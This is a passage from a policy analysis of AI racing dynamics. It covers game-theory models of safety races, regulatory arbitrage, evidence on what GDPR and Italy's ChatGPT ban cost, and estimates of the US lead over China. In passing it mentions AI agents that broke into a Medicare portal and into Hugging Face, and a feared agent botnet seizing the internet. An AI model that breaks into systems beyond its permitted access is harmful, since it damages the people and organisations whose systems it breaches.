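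Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build up a lead in secret before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information, but the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so they can use information only to judge how much safety to give up. Firms that can watch each other over time can also respond when one of them speeds up, and the prospect of a response discourages cheating. Governments compete over years, so their situation seems closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. This gives them a reason to disclose what their firms' best models can do, at least when each can respond to the other.

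Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition speeds up three AI laboratories. By Gan's estimate, racing laboratories would take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed or fitted many of the other inputs.

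In Gan's model, laboratories go too fast because each wants the commercial prize for arriving first and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan attributes 65% of the difference in risk to the prize, or 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. The rest comes from the danger that each laboratory imposes on others, so laboratories would still go faster than the common rule allows even if they stopped competing for the prize. One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan also doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American companies signed in September 2026, would slow the race. The accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

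*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about countries. A country that holds back alone is exposed to foreign progress, though both countries would benefit if both held back. The paper adds that one country's pacing rules can even raise global risk, which could happen, for instance, if the more careful country is the one that slows down. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is slightly more hopeful, suggesting that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

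### What the models leave out

Most of these models have a single prize, but a country that comes second might still get most of the benefits of AI, such as better medicines and higher productivity. If second place were worth 90% as much as first, enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model would be only 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 would be enough for complete safety. But a careful winner wouldn't end the danger if the race continued. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own system, perhaps with fewer precautions.

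The number of countries also matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two evenly matched players, although it acknowledges that companies and smaller states could take part too. Each new participant is another party to persuade, and Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that it would usually make the race more dangerous.

Roussel and colleagues point out that an American governing party also competes with the opposition at home, with a presidential election every four years. It may care more about jobs and share prices before the next vote than about a catastrophe that might come a decade later. Companies lobby it too. A government could therefore regulate too little for purely domestic reasons and blame foreign competition.

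Domestic politics can also work against deregulation. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters said that the United States would lose to China without the ban (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*), but it never became law. Voters are often more cautious than the companies. In a Future of Life Institute poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

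The weakest assumption in these economic models is probably that safety always slows development. Even in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the prisoner's dilemma arises only if making AI systems follow human intentions slows their progress. Governments have little reason to fear requiring precautions that also help companies compete. A company that protects its AI model from thieves also protects its lead, and customers will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete their files. The economic models apply better to precautions that take a lot of time, such as months of testing before release, or that limit what an AI system can do.

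### Firms that can leave

Competition can also weaken rules through regulatory arbitrage. This can happen between close allies and over ordinary rules, such as those on privacy, even when there is no single prize to win and no risk of catastrophe.

Suppose two friendly countries each have an AI laboratory that brings in 10 units a year in taxes and wages. A strict rule would spare each country 4 units a year in harm, but if only one country adopts it, its laboratory has a 50% chance of moving to the other. The strict country would lose 5 on average to save 4, so neither regulates alone. If both adopted the rule, neither laboratory would gain by moving, and each country would be 4 better off. But each could then expect to gain 5 by relaxing its rule and attracting the other's laboratory, so even friendly countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of a move were only 30%, a country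 that regulated alone would lose 3 on average to save 4, and would be better off doing so.

The break-even chance in this example is 40%, but a real government doesn't know how likely a firm is to leave, and the firm has a reason to exaggerate the chance. Abiri cites a Reuters report from May 2023 in which OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the European Union if its rules were too hard to meet. The EU adopted its AI Act the following year, and OpenAI has kept selling there. Such a threat may still influence a law while legislators are drafting it. Investment is also easier to redirect than a company, since a firm can keep its researchers where they are and build its next data centre elsewhere.

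A firm cannot escape a rule by relocating if the rule covers every AI product sold in a country's market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way the EU exports such rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a global firm complies with the strictest regime it faces and then lobbies other governments to adopt the same standard. Since it has already paid to comply, it benefits when its competitors have to pay too. Competition between firms then leads to stricter rules.

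The Brussels effect depends on a market that firms don't want to lose, and it works best on what they sell. Firms can more easily escape rules about how they train models or use them internally, by moving the work abroad. These rules would also matter most for an agent like the one that broke into the Medicare portal.

Firms may be able to choose between national regulators even under a single law. The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop AI systems under the supervision of a national authority. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that companies will look for the country with the easiest sandbox, and calls for member states to coordinate. This suggests that a common rule also needs fairly even enforcement.

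### How experts rate the danger

Models can show how competition might lead to disaster, but not how likely that is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put that question to experts using the Delphi method, in which participants rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks, each judging the severity of those within their own expertise. The study defined "competitive dynamics" as developers or states racing for advantage and becoming more likely to release unsafe systems.

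Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition by 2030 at 16.6% if governments and companies carried on as usual, and at 7% if they took practical, cost-effective measures. Catastrophic harm included financial losses above US$100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, so the 16.6% is not the chance of a million deaths.

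Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. They deliberately left the practical measures vague, so one expert may have imagined a testing law and another a treaty. They also did not separate competition between countries from competition between companies. Still, the drop from 16.6% to 7% was among the largest for the 24 risks. The experts seem to think that governments could do a lot about competition, although the drop may be large partly because the risk started high.

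### Does deregulation buy security?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that governments are wrong to think they gain from weak rules, even when they are competing with other countries. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice", and says it rests on three false promises.

Abiri disputes that deregulating AI would give a country a lasting lead, faster innovation or better national security. He says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country would be giving up lasting safeguards for an advantage that soon disappears. He also argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and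 innovation concerns the environment, and it may not carry over to AI. He expects deregulation to weaken national security, first by making disinformation and cyberattacks easier, then by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually by encouraging countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

The best answer to Abiri starts from his own evidence about the lead. If a country is only a few months ahead, a rule that delays it by a few months could erase its lead. Even a small gap on tests might matter a lot if AI starts speeding up AI research, because the leader could then pull away. Strict American rules also would not stop someone from using a dangerous Chinese model. A government can therefore agree with Abiri that everyone would be safer if all countries had strict rules, and still believe that adopting them alone would make it less safe. In a prisoner's dilemma,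 the only country to stop does worse than if it had continued, which weakens Abiri's conclusion that the only way to win is "not to play".

This answer is convincing only for some rules. A rule requiring OpenAI to contain its models better would have protected Hugging Face whatever China did, and the United States could have kept its lead. The answer is not convincing for a long pause in training, because a less careful rival could take the lead in the meantime. The country that paused could then lose its influence over the technology and still suffer the disaster it was trying to prevent.

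## How much does safety regulation cost a country's AI firms?

Strict rules disadvantage a country's AI firms only if they impose costs that foreign competitors avoid. Economists have barely measured the cost of AI safety rules. The closest cases they have studied are the EU's privacy law, which affected start-ups and mobile apps, and Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT.

### When is a rule unnecessary?

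People often call a rule unnecessary just because they dislike it. The complaint is testable if "unnecessary" means that the rule costs more than the harm it prevents, or that it duplicates another rule. The test should compare the rule with what firms would do without it. If a developer already pays outsiders to test its models, a law requiring such tests adds little cost and little safety.

Suppose a testing rule costs a country's firms $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage from 2% to 1%. The rule prevents an average of $100 million of harm a year, which is more than it costs. But if 70% of the damage would happen abroad, the country gains only $30 million a year. A government that counts only harm to its own citizens will conclude that the rule isn't worth its cost, even though the world as a whole is better off with it.

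*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists many costs that AI companies can shift onto other people, from higher electricity bills near data centres to catastrophic risk. A calculation that leaves these out will make safety rules look worse than they are. Some harms are also hard to price. Faivre and Cen suggest that rights violations, such as loss of privacy, may be poorly suited to a tax. For similar reasons, they are hard to include in a cost-benefit analysis.

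Duplication is easier to recognise. If two American states each make a company hire an auditor to check the same safeguards, the second audit may cost as much as the first but will probably prevent much less harm. The second audit could still be worthwhile if the first auditor was careless.

A rule can cost firms money in four ways:

- Compliance cost is what a firm spends on lawyers, tests, records and staff in order to obey.
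- Delay costs a firm the sales and progress it would have made while it waits to release a product.
- Lost investment is money that investors would have put into the firm without the rule.
- Relocation moves work abroad, and the country loses the taxes and wages that came with it.

Adding up all four would overstate the total. An investor who offers less for a start-up because of its future legal bills has already taken the compliance cost into account.

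### Privacy law and investment

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. It restricts how companies collect and use personal data, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to 4% of its global revenue.

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman examined how the GDPR affected venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies in return for a share of them. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in the number of European deals after the law with the change in the United States over the same period. The American figures show roughly what might have happened in Europe without the GDPR.

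EU ventures made 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American ones after GDPR enforcement began in 2018, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). For instance, if European deals would otherwise have risen from 100 to 120 a month, they fell to about 89 instead. The reduction was about 31% for ventures that relied more on data and 34% for early-stage deals. The effects were much smaller between 2016 and 2018, when the law existed but nobody was enforcing it. This pattern makes it more likely that the GDPR was responsible, since a general slump in Europe would not have hit data-heavy firms especially hard at that moment.

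Europe probably lost less than 26.1% of its deals, however. Suppose Europe and the United States each had 100 deals a month, and the GDPR led investors to move ten of them from Europe to the United States. Europe would then have 90 and the United States 110, a gap of 18%, although Europe had lost only 10%. A government worried about competition would care about both the gap and the loss. The data also end in April 2019, less than a year after enforcement began, and INFORMS reports that the effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six. Some investors may have been waiting to see how strictly the authorities would apply the law.

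*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) added a third comparison, between industries that were more and less exposed to data rules. A boom across American technology would lift both kinds of industry, so it would not distort the result. In the more exposed European industries, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2%. American investors also led fewer rounds. Lead investors often help judge a start-up and organise its funding, so a European start-up might lose good advice as well as money.

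### The apps that disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3.3% of usage. The fall in new apps matters more, because developers can't predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that later reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%.

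These are large effects, but the GDPR may not have caused all of them. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no proper control group, because the law applies to any company handling EU residents' data. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared. In six distant countries, including Japan and India, developers lost between 37.7% and 50% of their apps. Either the GDPR affected those developers about as much as it affected EU developers, or something else was removing apps everywhere.

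Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google, not the GDPR, caused the drop in the number of apps in its store. In 2018, Google was purging outdated apps and apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. Apple's store had no similar drop in its number of apps, although the GDPR applied equally there. Janßen and colleagues found that apps were more likely to leave if they asked for sensitive data or if their developers had seldom updated them. They took both patterns as signs of the GDPR, but Google's purge would have removed the same apps.

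The critics' case is weaker for new apps, because Janßen and colleagues show that their number also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's purge cannot explain. The decline began before the GDPR took effect, perhaps because developers anticipated the law, though a saturated app market could have caused a similar decline. Their survey of 650 German app developers is better evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The GDPR clearly stopped some apps, but the headline figures are probably too high.

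### Italy without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting users object to the use of their data for training. The order came without warning and affected only one country, so researchers could compare the country with its neighbours.

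The best-known result is also the least reliable. Using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the output of Italian programmers fell by about 50% in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT. The 50% refers only to software releases by users who had listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day about 2.4% of these users released something, and the ban reduced that to about 1.2%. They found no clear effect on broader measures of these users' output, or on users who had listed no organisation.

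Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their earlier paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which has a different result. It compares the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban with the four after it, for more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. The overall output of experienced programmers did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing novices down. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, or hide their location to get round the ban.

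Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months instead of eight days. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, and that novices had gained the most from having it. They argue that a few days are too short to see the effects because programmers design, write and test software in longer cycles. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't explain why novices would produce more in the first few days and less later. Their estimate still seems the best of the three, and over a ban of 20 working days it amounts to about a day and a quarter of lost work per programmer.

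Investors also reacted to the ban. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, ranked Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist with. During the ban, the shares of more exposed companies did about 9% worse than those of less exposed ones, in a comparison that also used similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The shares had not clearly recovered two months after the ban ended, perhaps because investors expected more interventions. But Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the Italian stock market as a whole, and they suggest that some large companies may have gained because the ban held back smaller competitors.

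The 9% comes from a working paper by Bertomeu, Lin and two colleagues. Their later peer-reviewed paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who followed the same companies.

Bertomeu told the Olin Blog, run by his business school, that regulators should always weigh costs and benefits and consult the public, and that Italy's regulator had done neither. That is a good argument about procedure, but all these studies measured what Italy lost, not what Italians gained in privacy, so they can't show that the ban did more harm than it prevented.

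### From privacy to frontier safety

The GDPR covers a huge number of firms, most of them small, whereas a frontier-safety law might apply to fewer than a dozen very large ones. A data protection officer is a heavy expense for someone who makes an app at home, but the salary would be negligible for a frontier developer. The GDPR also limited how firms could earn money, while a duty to report accidents doesn't stop a company from selling anything. In the survey by Janßen and colleagues, 38% of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue under their new arrangements.

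The Italian ban is an even worse guide, because the studies measured its effects on people who use AI, not what it cost OpenAI, an American company. The changes Italy wanted can't have been very expensive, since OpenAI made them within four weeks to get back into a single national market. The ban is a better guide to what a country loses if its rules lead a foreign developer to withhold a product.

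But some of these differences could make safety rules more expensive than privacy rules. A requirement to test a model for six months before release could hurt a frontier developer more than the GDPR did, and no privacy study would have measured that effect.

### Estimates for the AI Act

Most figures for the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act are forecasts. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems and add up to 17% to development costs. It adds that these costs give firms a reason to look for ways around the law, but that fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue encourage them to comply strictly.

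Both estimates date from the debate over the European Commission's first draft. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of the law, put the cost at up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized company with a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's own cost study, objected in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) to how people were using the 17% figure. They said it applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that did none of the required work already, so a company that already did some of it would pay less.

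The 2021 estimates also came before the EU added duties for the most capable general-purpose models, so they don't cover the rules that matter most to frontier developers. Nobody can yet check the estimates properly against experience, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed only 15 people at companies preparing for the Act. Seven of them spent less than ten hours a month working out and checking their legal obligations, including those under the GDPR. Just one organisation had fully put its internal requirements into practice, and the hours will presumably rise when others do.

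There is some evidence that regulation leads firms to delay or withhold products. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) mentions that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. European businesses lost access to the model, at least for a time, but Meta could still sell or release it everywhere else. Meta also had a reason to emphasise regulation, because it was trying to influence how the EU applied its rules.

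*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) shows why it is difficult to see the AI Act's effects in figures for AI investment. Someone could choose figures to support either blame or praise for the Act. Very large deals make up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. If they made up the same share of a country's total one year and there were none the next, the total would fall by 73% even if nothing had changed for ordinary start-ups. The figures also depend on how Europe is defined. In 2025, computing infrastructure received 65.21% of venture investment in AI in Europe as a whole, but 27.8% in the EU's 27 member states.

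### An audit in Illinois

American state laws on frontier AI are newer still, and no published measurements of their costs seem to exist. Simple arithmetic can still put a limit on some of those costs. Illinois requires a yearly audit of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the audit cost $5 million, which is not an official estimate, a company just above the threshold would pay about 1% of its revenue, and one with revenue of $20 billion would pay 0.025%.

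Comparing the cost with revenue can understate the burden, because a developer may be spending more than it earns. A company with no profit has to take the $5 million from something else, such as researchers or computing power. That is still a small amount for a business of this size, and the threshold exempts start-ups.

The $5 million audit would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by more than half a percentage point. An audit that only checks whether the company has filled in its forms probably wouldn't do this, but one that finds a flaw in the isolation of a test environment might.

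Duplication and delay could make the audit much more expensive. If ten states each required their own version, the bill could reach $50 million, or 10% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The complaint about duplication is strongest here, and the states could address it by accepting one another's audits. If an audit delayed a new model by two months and customers went to a competitor in the meantime, a company that would have earned $10 million a month from the model would lose $20 million, four times the auditor's fee. A yearly audit can avoid this by taking place while the company keeps releasing models.

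### Do polluters flee?

Economists have spent decades studying a similar worry about pollution, the "pollution-haven hypothesis" that dirty industries move to countries with lax environmental laws. In *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (1995), Adam Jaffe, Steven Peterson and colleagues reviewed the American evidence and found little sign that regulation did large harm to competitiveness. For most industries, controlling pollution cost little compared with wages, materials and transport, so few firms would have moved because of it.

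Later studies found clearer effects where the costs were high. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor, 2008) found that in American trade with Canada and Mexico, the industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Michael Greenstone, 2002) estimated that American counties under strict clean-air rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, relative to counties under laxer rules. Some of those jobs may have moved to the laxer counties.

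Governments have also given industries incentives to stay. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) explains that many carbon-trading systems give companies free permits, partly to stop them from moving somewhere with laxer rules. Few firms have left, which may be because such exemptions work or because strict rules are harmless.

A data centre can serve distant customers more easily than a steelworks can, because sending a model's answers across a border costs almost nothing. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on electricity or water could lead AI companies to look for the lowest rate and move their computing abroad. But rules about how a laboratory tests its models are less likely to push work abroad, because researchers are harder to move than data centres.

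### The Porter hypothesis

The economist Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules can make firms more competitive by pushing them to find savings they had overlooked. Abiri's claim that environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD is an example of this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis.

Bornstein and Bedi see something similar in AI. They argue that American export controls, which limited Chinese developers' access to the best chips, encouraged the Chinese company DeepSeek to find more efficient methods. Its models then matched leading ones at a fraction of their cost. Bornstein and Bedi use the case to support their proposal for tradable permits that would reward efficient AI.

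Porter's critics ask why a firm would need a law to make it do something profitable. Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney, in *Tightening Environmental Standards* (1995), accepted that rules lead some firms to find savings but argued that the savings are usually much smaller than the cost of the rules. DeepSeek's success shows that a talented company can do well despite a shortage of chips, but it doesn't answer the critics, because the company might have done better with more chips. Chip limits also reward efficiency directly, since a developer that uses less computing power can build more with what it has, while a duty to test for dangerous abilities offers no such reward. The Porter hypothesis may hold for some safety rules, but a government would be unwise to count on it.

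### How far the Brussels effect reaches

Under the Brussels effect, a firm adopts a large market's strict rules everywhere, so the firms based in that market are at less of a disadvantage. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford argues that this depends partly on whether a firm can cheaply make different versions of a product for different markets. If it can, it may follow the strict rules only where it has to.

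The study of apps by Janßen and colleagues contains some evidence for the effect. Apps that disappeared from the German version of Google's store also disappeared from versions for countries outside the EU. Developers may have withdrawn their apps everywhere because of the GDPR, though Google's purge could again be the cause.

AI companies have found it fairly easy to treat Europe separately. Bertomeu and colleagues note that Google released its chatbot Bard in Europe only in July 2023, months after its launch elsewhere. Meta has also withheld a model from Europe. An AI company can block a country's users with a few lines of code, whereas a carmaker would need a separate production line to make a different car for that country. But training a second model is much harder, so if a rule changes how a company trains its model, and the company wants European customers, it may well sell the same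 safer model everywhere.

The Brussels effect may also favour big foreign firms over small local ones. Suppose each has to spend €400,000 on complying with EU rules to sell a product in Europe. That is 0.004% of revenue for a foreign company with global sales of €10 billion, but 20% for a European start-up with sales of €2 million.

### Which rules could hold firms back?

Whether a rule harms competitiveness depends mostly on the firm's size and on whether the firm has to wait. The table gives the most plausible effects, assuming foreign competitors don't face the same rule.

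| Rule | Main cost | Likely effect on competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Accident reports, safety plans and yearly audits for large developers | Fees and staff time | Small |
| The same duties for start-ups | Fixed costs on a small revenue, and more cautious investors | Possibly serious |
| Overlapping rules in many states | Repeated compliance | Grows with each set of rules |
| Tests that a model must pass before release | Delay | Small for days, potentially serious for months |
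| Limits on training or a long pause | Lost progress | Large |
| A sudden ban on a foreign product | Lost access for local users | Modest over a few weeks, unknown over years |

The GDPR studies support the warning about start-ups, and the Italian studies give some idea of the cost of a short ban. The other rows are based on reasoning and arithmetic. There seems to be no good measurement of how long safety tests delay a frontier model or what a month's delay costs its developer, though these numbers would matter most in an argument about falling behind another country.

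Good figures on what safety rules cost AI firms will be hard to get. Jia, Jin and Wagman could compare thousands of deals, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and one successful product could hide the effect of any law. Asking the companies isn't enough, since those that oppose a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost. A regulator could require developers to record when a model was ready, when the safety tests ended and when customers first got it. It could also collect auditors' invoices to check whether $5 million was a reasonable guess.

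## Would stricter rules let China overtake the United States?

Whether strict rules would seriously handicap the United States depends partly on its capability lead, which is how many months its best models are ahead of China's. A rule that delays American developers by three months would matter a lot if Chinese developers were four months behind, but much less if they were fourteen months behind.

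### Amodei's limit

The most careful version of the argument about China comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading frontier developers. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for "pacing", or slowing frontier AI so that safety work can keep up. First, AI has started to help build its own successors, and he thinks this has made progress much faster since about the summer of 2026. Second, he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

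Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer with the same sort of access as employees, and Anthropic has committed to this. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei doesn't want to stop training models, but he thinks an extra year or two before they become critically dangerous would greatly reduce the risk.

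But Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only so far. In a reply published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Qian quotes his view that pacing "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If the companies slow down by more than that, Chinese projects that aren't pacing themselves will pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible. He supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against the theft and copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

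Someone can accept this argument and still think that AI is very dangerous. A slowdown gives researchers time to make the most capable systems safe, but only while the careful country is building them. Once another country overtakes it, its researchers are working on the second-best models, and it has less to offer in a negotiation. The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* leads to a similar conclusion, since the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

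### How long is the lead?

The best Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026). This lag is the time since an American model first reached the score of the current best Chinese model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, or standard tests. The estimate is based on release dates. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese laboratories seem to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead.

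The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a similar gap. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. It was nearly level in mathematics and further behind in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software. CAISI also reported that the gap was growing, but an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it as fairly steady, and The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda.

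The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a smaller estimate in July 2026. It judged that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. AISI's estimate covers only cyber tasks, so it doesn't show how far behind China is overall. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch later found the best open-weight model to be six to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity.

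Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how much the choice of test matters. In July 2026 it became the first Chinese model to top a popular coding ranking. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". AISI and CAISI then jointly tested it on 41 weaknesses in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32.2% on average, against 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

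Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes the gap as "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* gives the scores as 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one. Under the usual formula for such ratings, this 39-point difference means the American model would win about 56% of the votes between them.

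The 2.7% gap means very little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without any change in the models. Voters may also be unable to tell which of two good answers to a difficult question is right. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record. Arena's gap had been 0.4% in February 2025, so the newspaper presumably used a different measure.

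Even the figures in months can change quickly. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 166 on Epoch's index, just below the top. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. One good release from either country can change the size of the American lead overnight. Six to nine months seems a fair estimate of the general lead in late 2026.

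### How long would it last?

Suppose the United States leads by six months and China keeps going at its present speed. If American developers stop completely, China catches up in six months. If they go at half speed, China catches up in 12 months, because they make six months' progress in that time while China makes twelve.

The American lead would last longer if China learns partly by copying, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. If half of China's progress came from copying American models, then halving American speed would also slow China, to three-quarters of its old speed. A six-month lead would shrink by only a quarter of a month each month and would last two years. In general, the time a lead lasts is its current length divided by the share of speed that the United States gives up, then divided by the share of China's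 progress that doesn't depend on copying.

| American speed | Time until China draws level, if it copies nothing | Time until China draws level, if half its progress is copied |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarters | 24 months | 48 months |

A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer but gives safety researchers no more extra time in total. Each slowdown in the middle column delays American progress by six months before China draws level, and each one in the last column delays it by 12. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which a six-month lead can't provide unless China copies a great deal or slows down too.

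ChinaTalk's estimate of how much China copies starts from work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. Chinese laboratories can also wait for training data to get cheaper, adopt methods that Americans have already shown to work, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

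ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American laboratories' computing power would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three, so a laboratory that gave up half its computing power would fall back by about three months. Holding new models back for longer safety tests might not reduce the lead at all, because Chinese laboratories would have to wait for those models too.

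These estimates are rough, and the copying may already be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that holds, an American slowdown would slow China less than the table suggests. But America's lead should start to grow, because China would have lost its main shortcut. ChinaTalk doubts that the safeguards will work so well for long, since resellers offer Chinese customers access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through other countries.

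Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks months are the wrong measure of the American lead. Parrack puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could then match the Chinese laboratory while working at just over half speed. Incidents such as failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have also set OpenAI back by weeks or months, so a steadier pace might lose less time than it seems.

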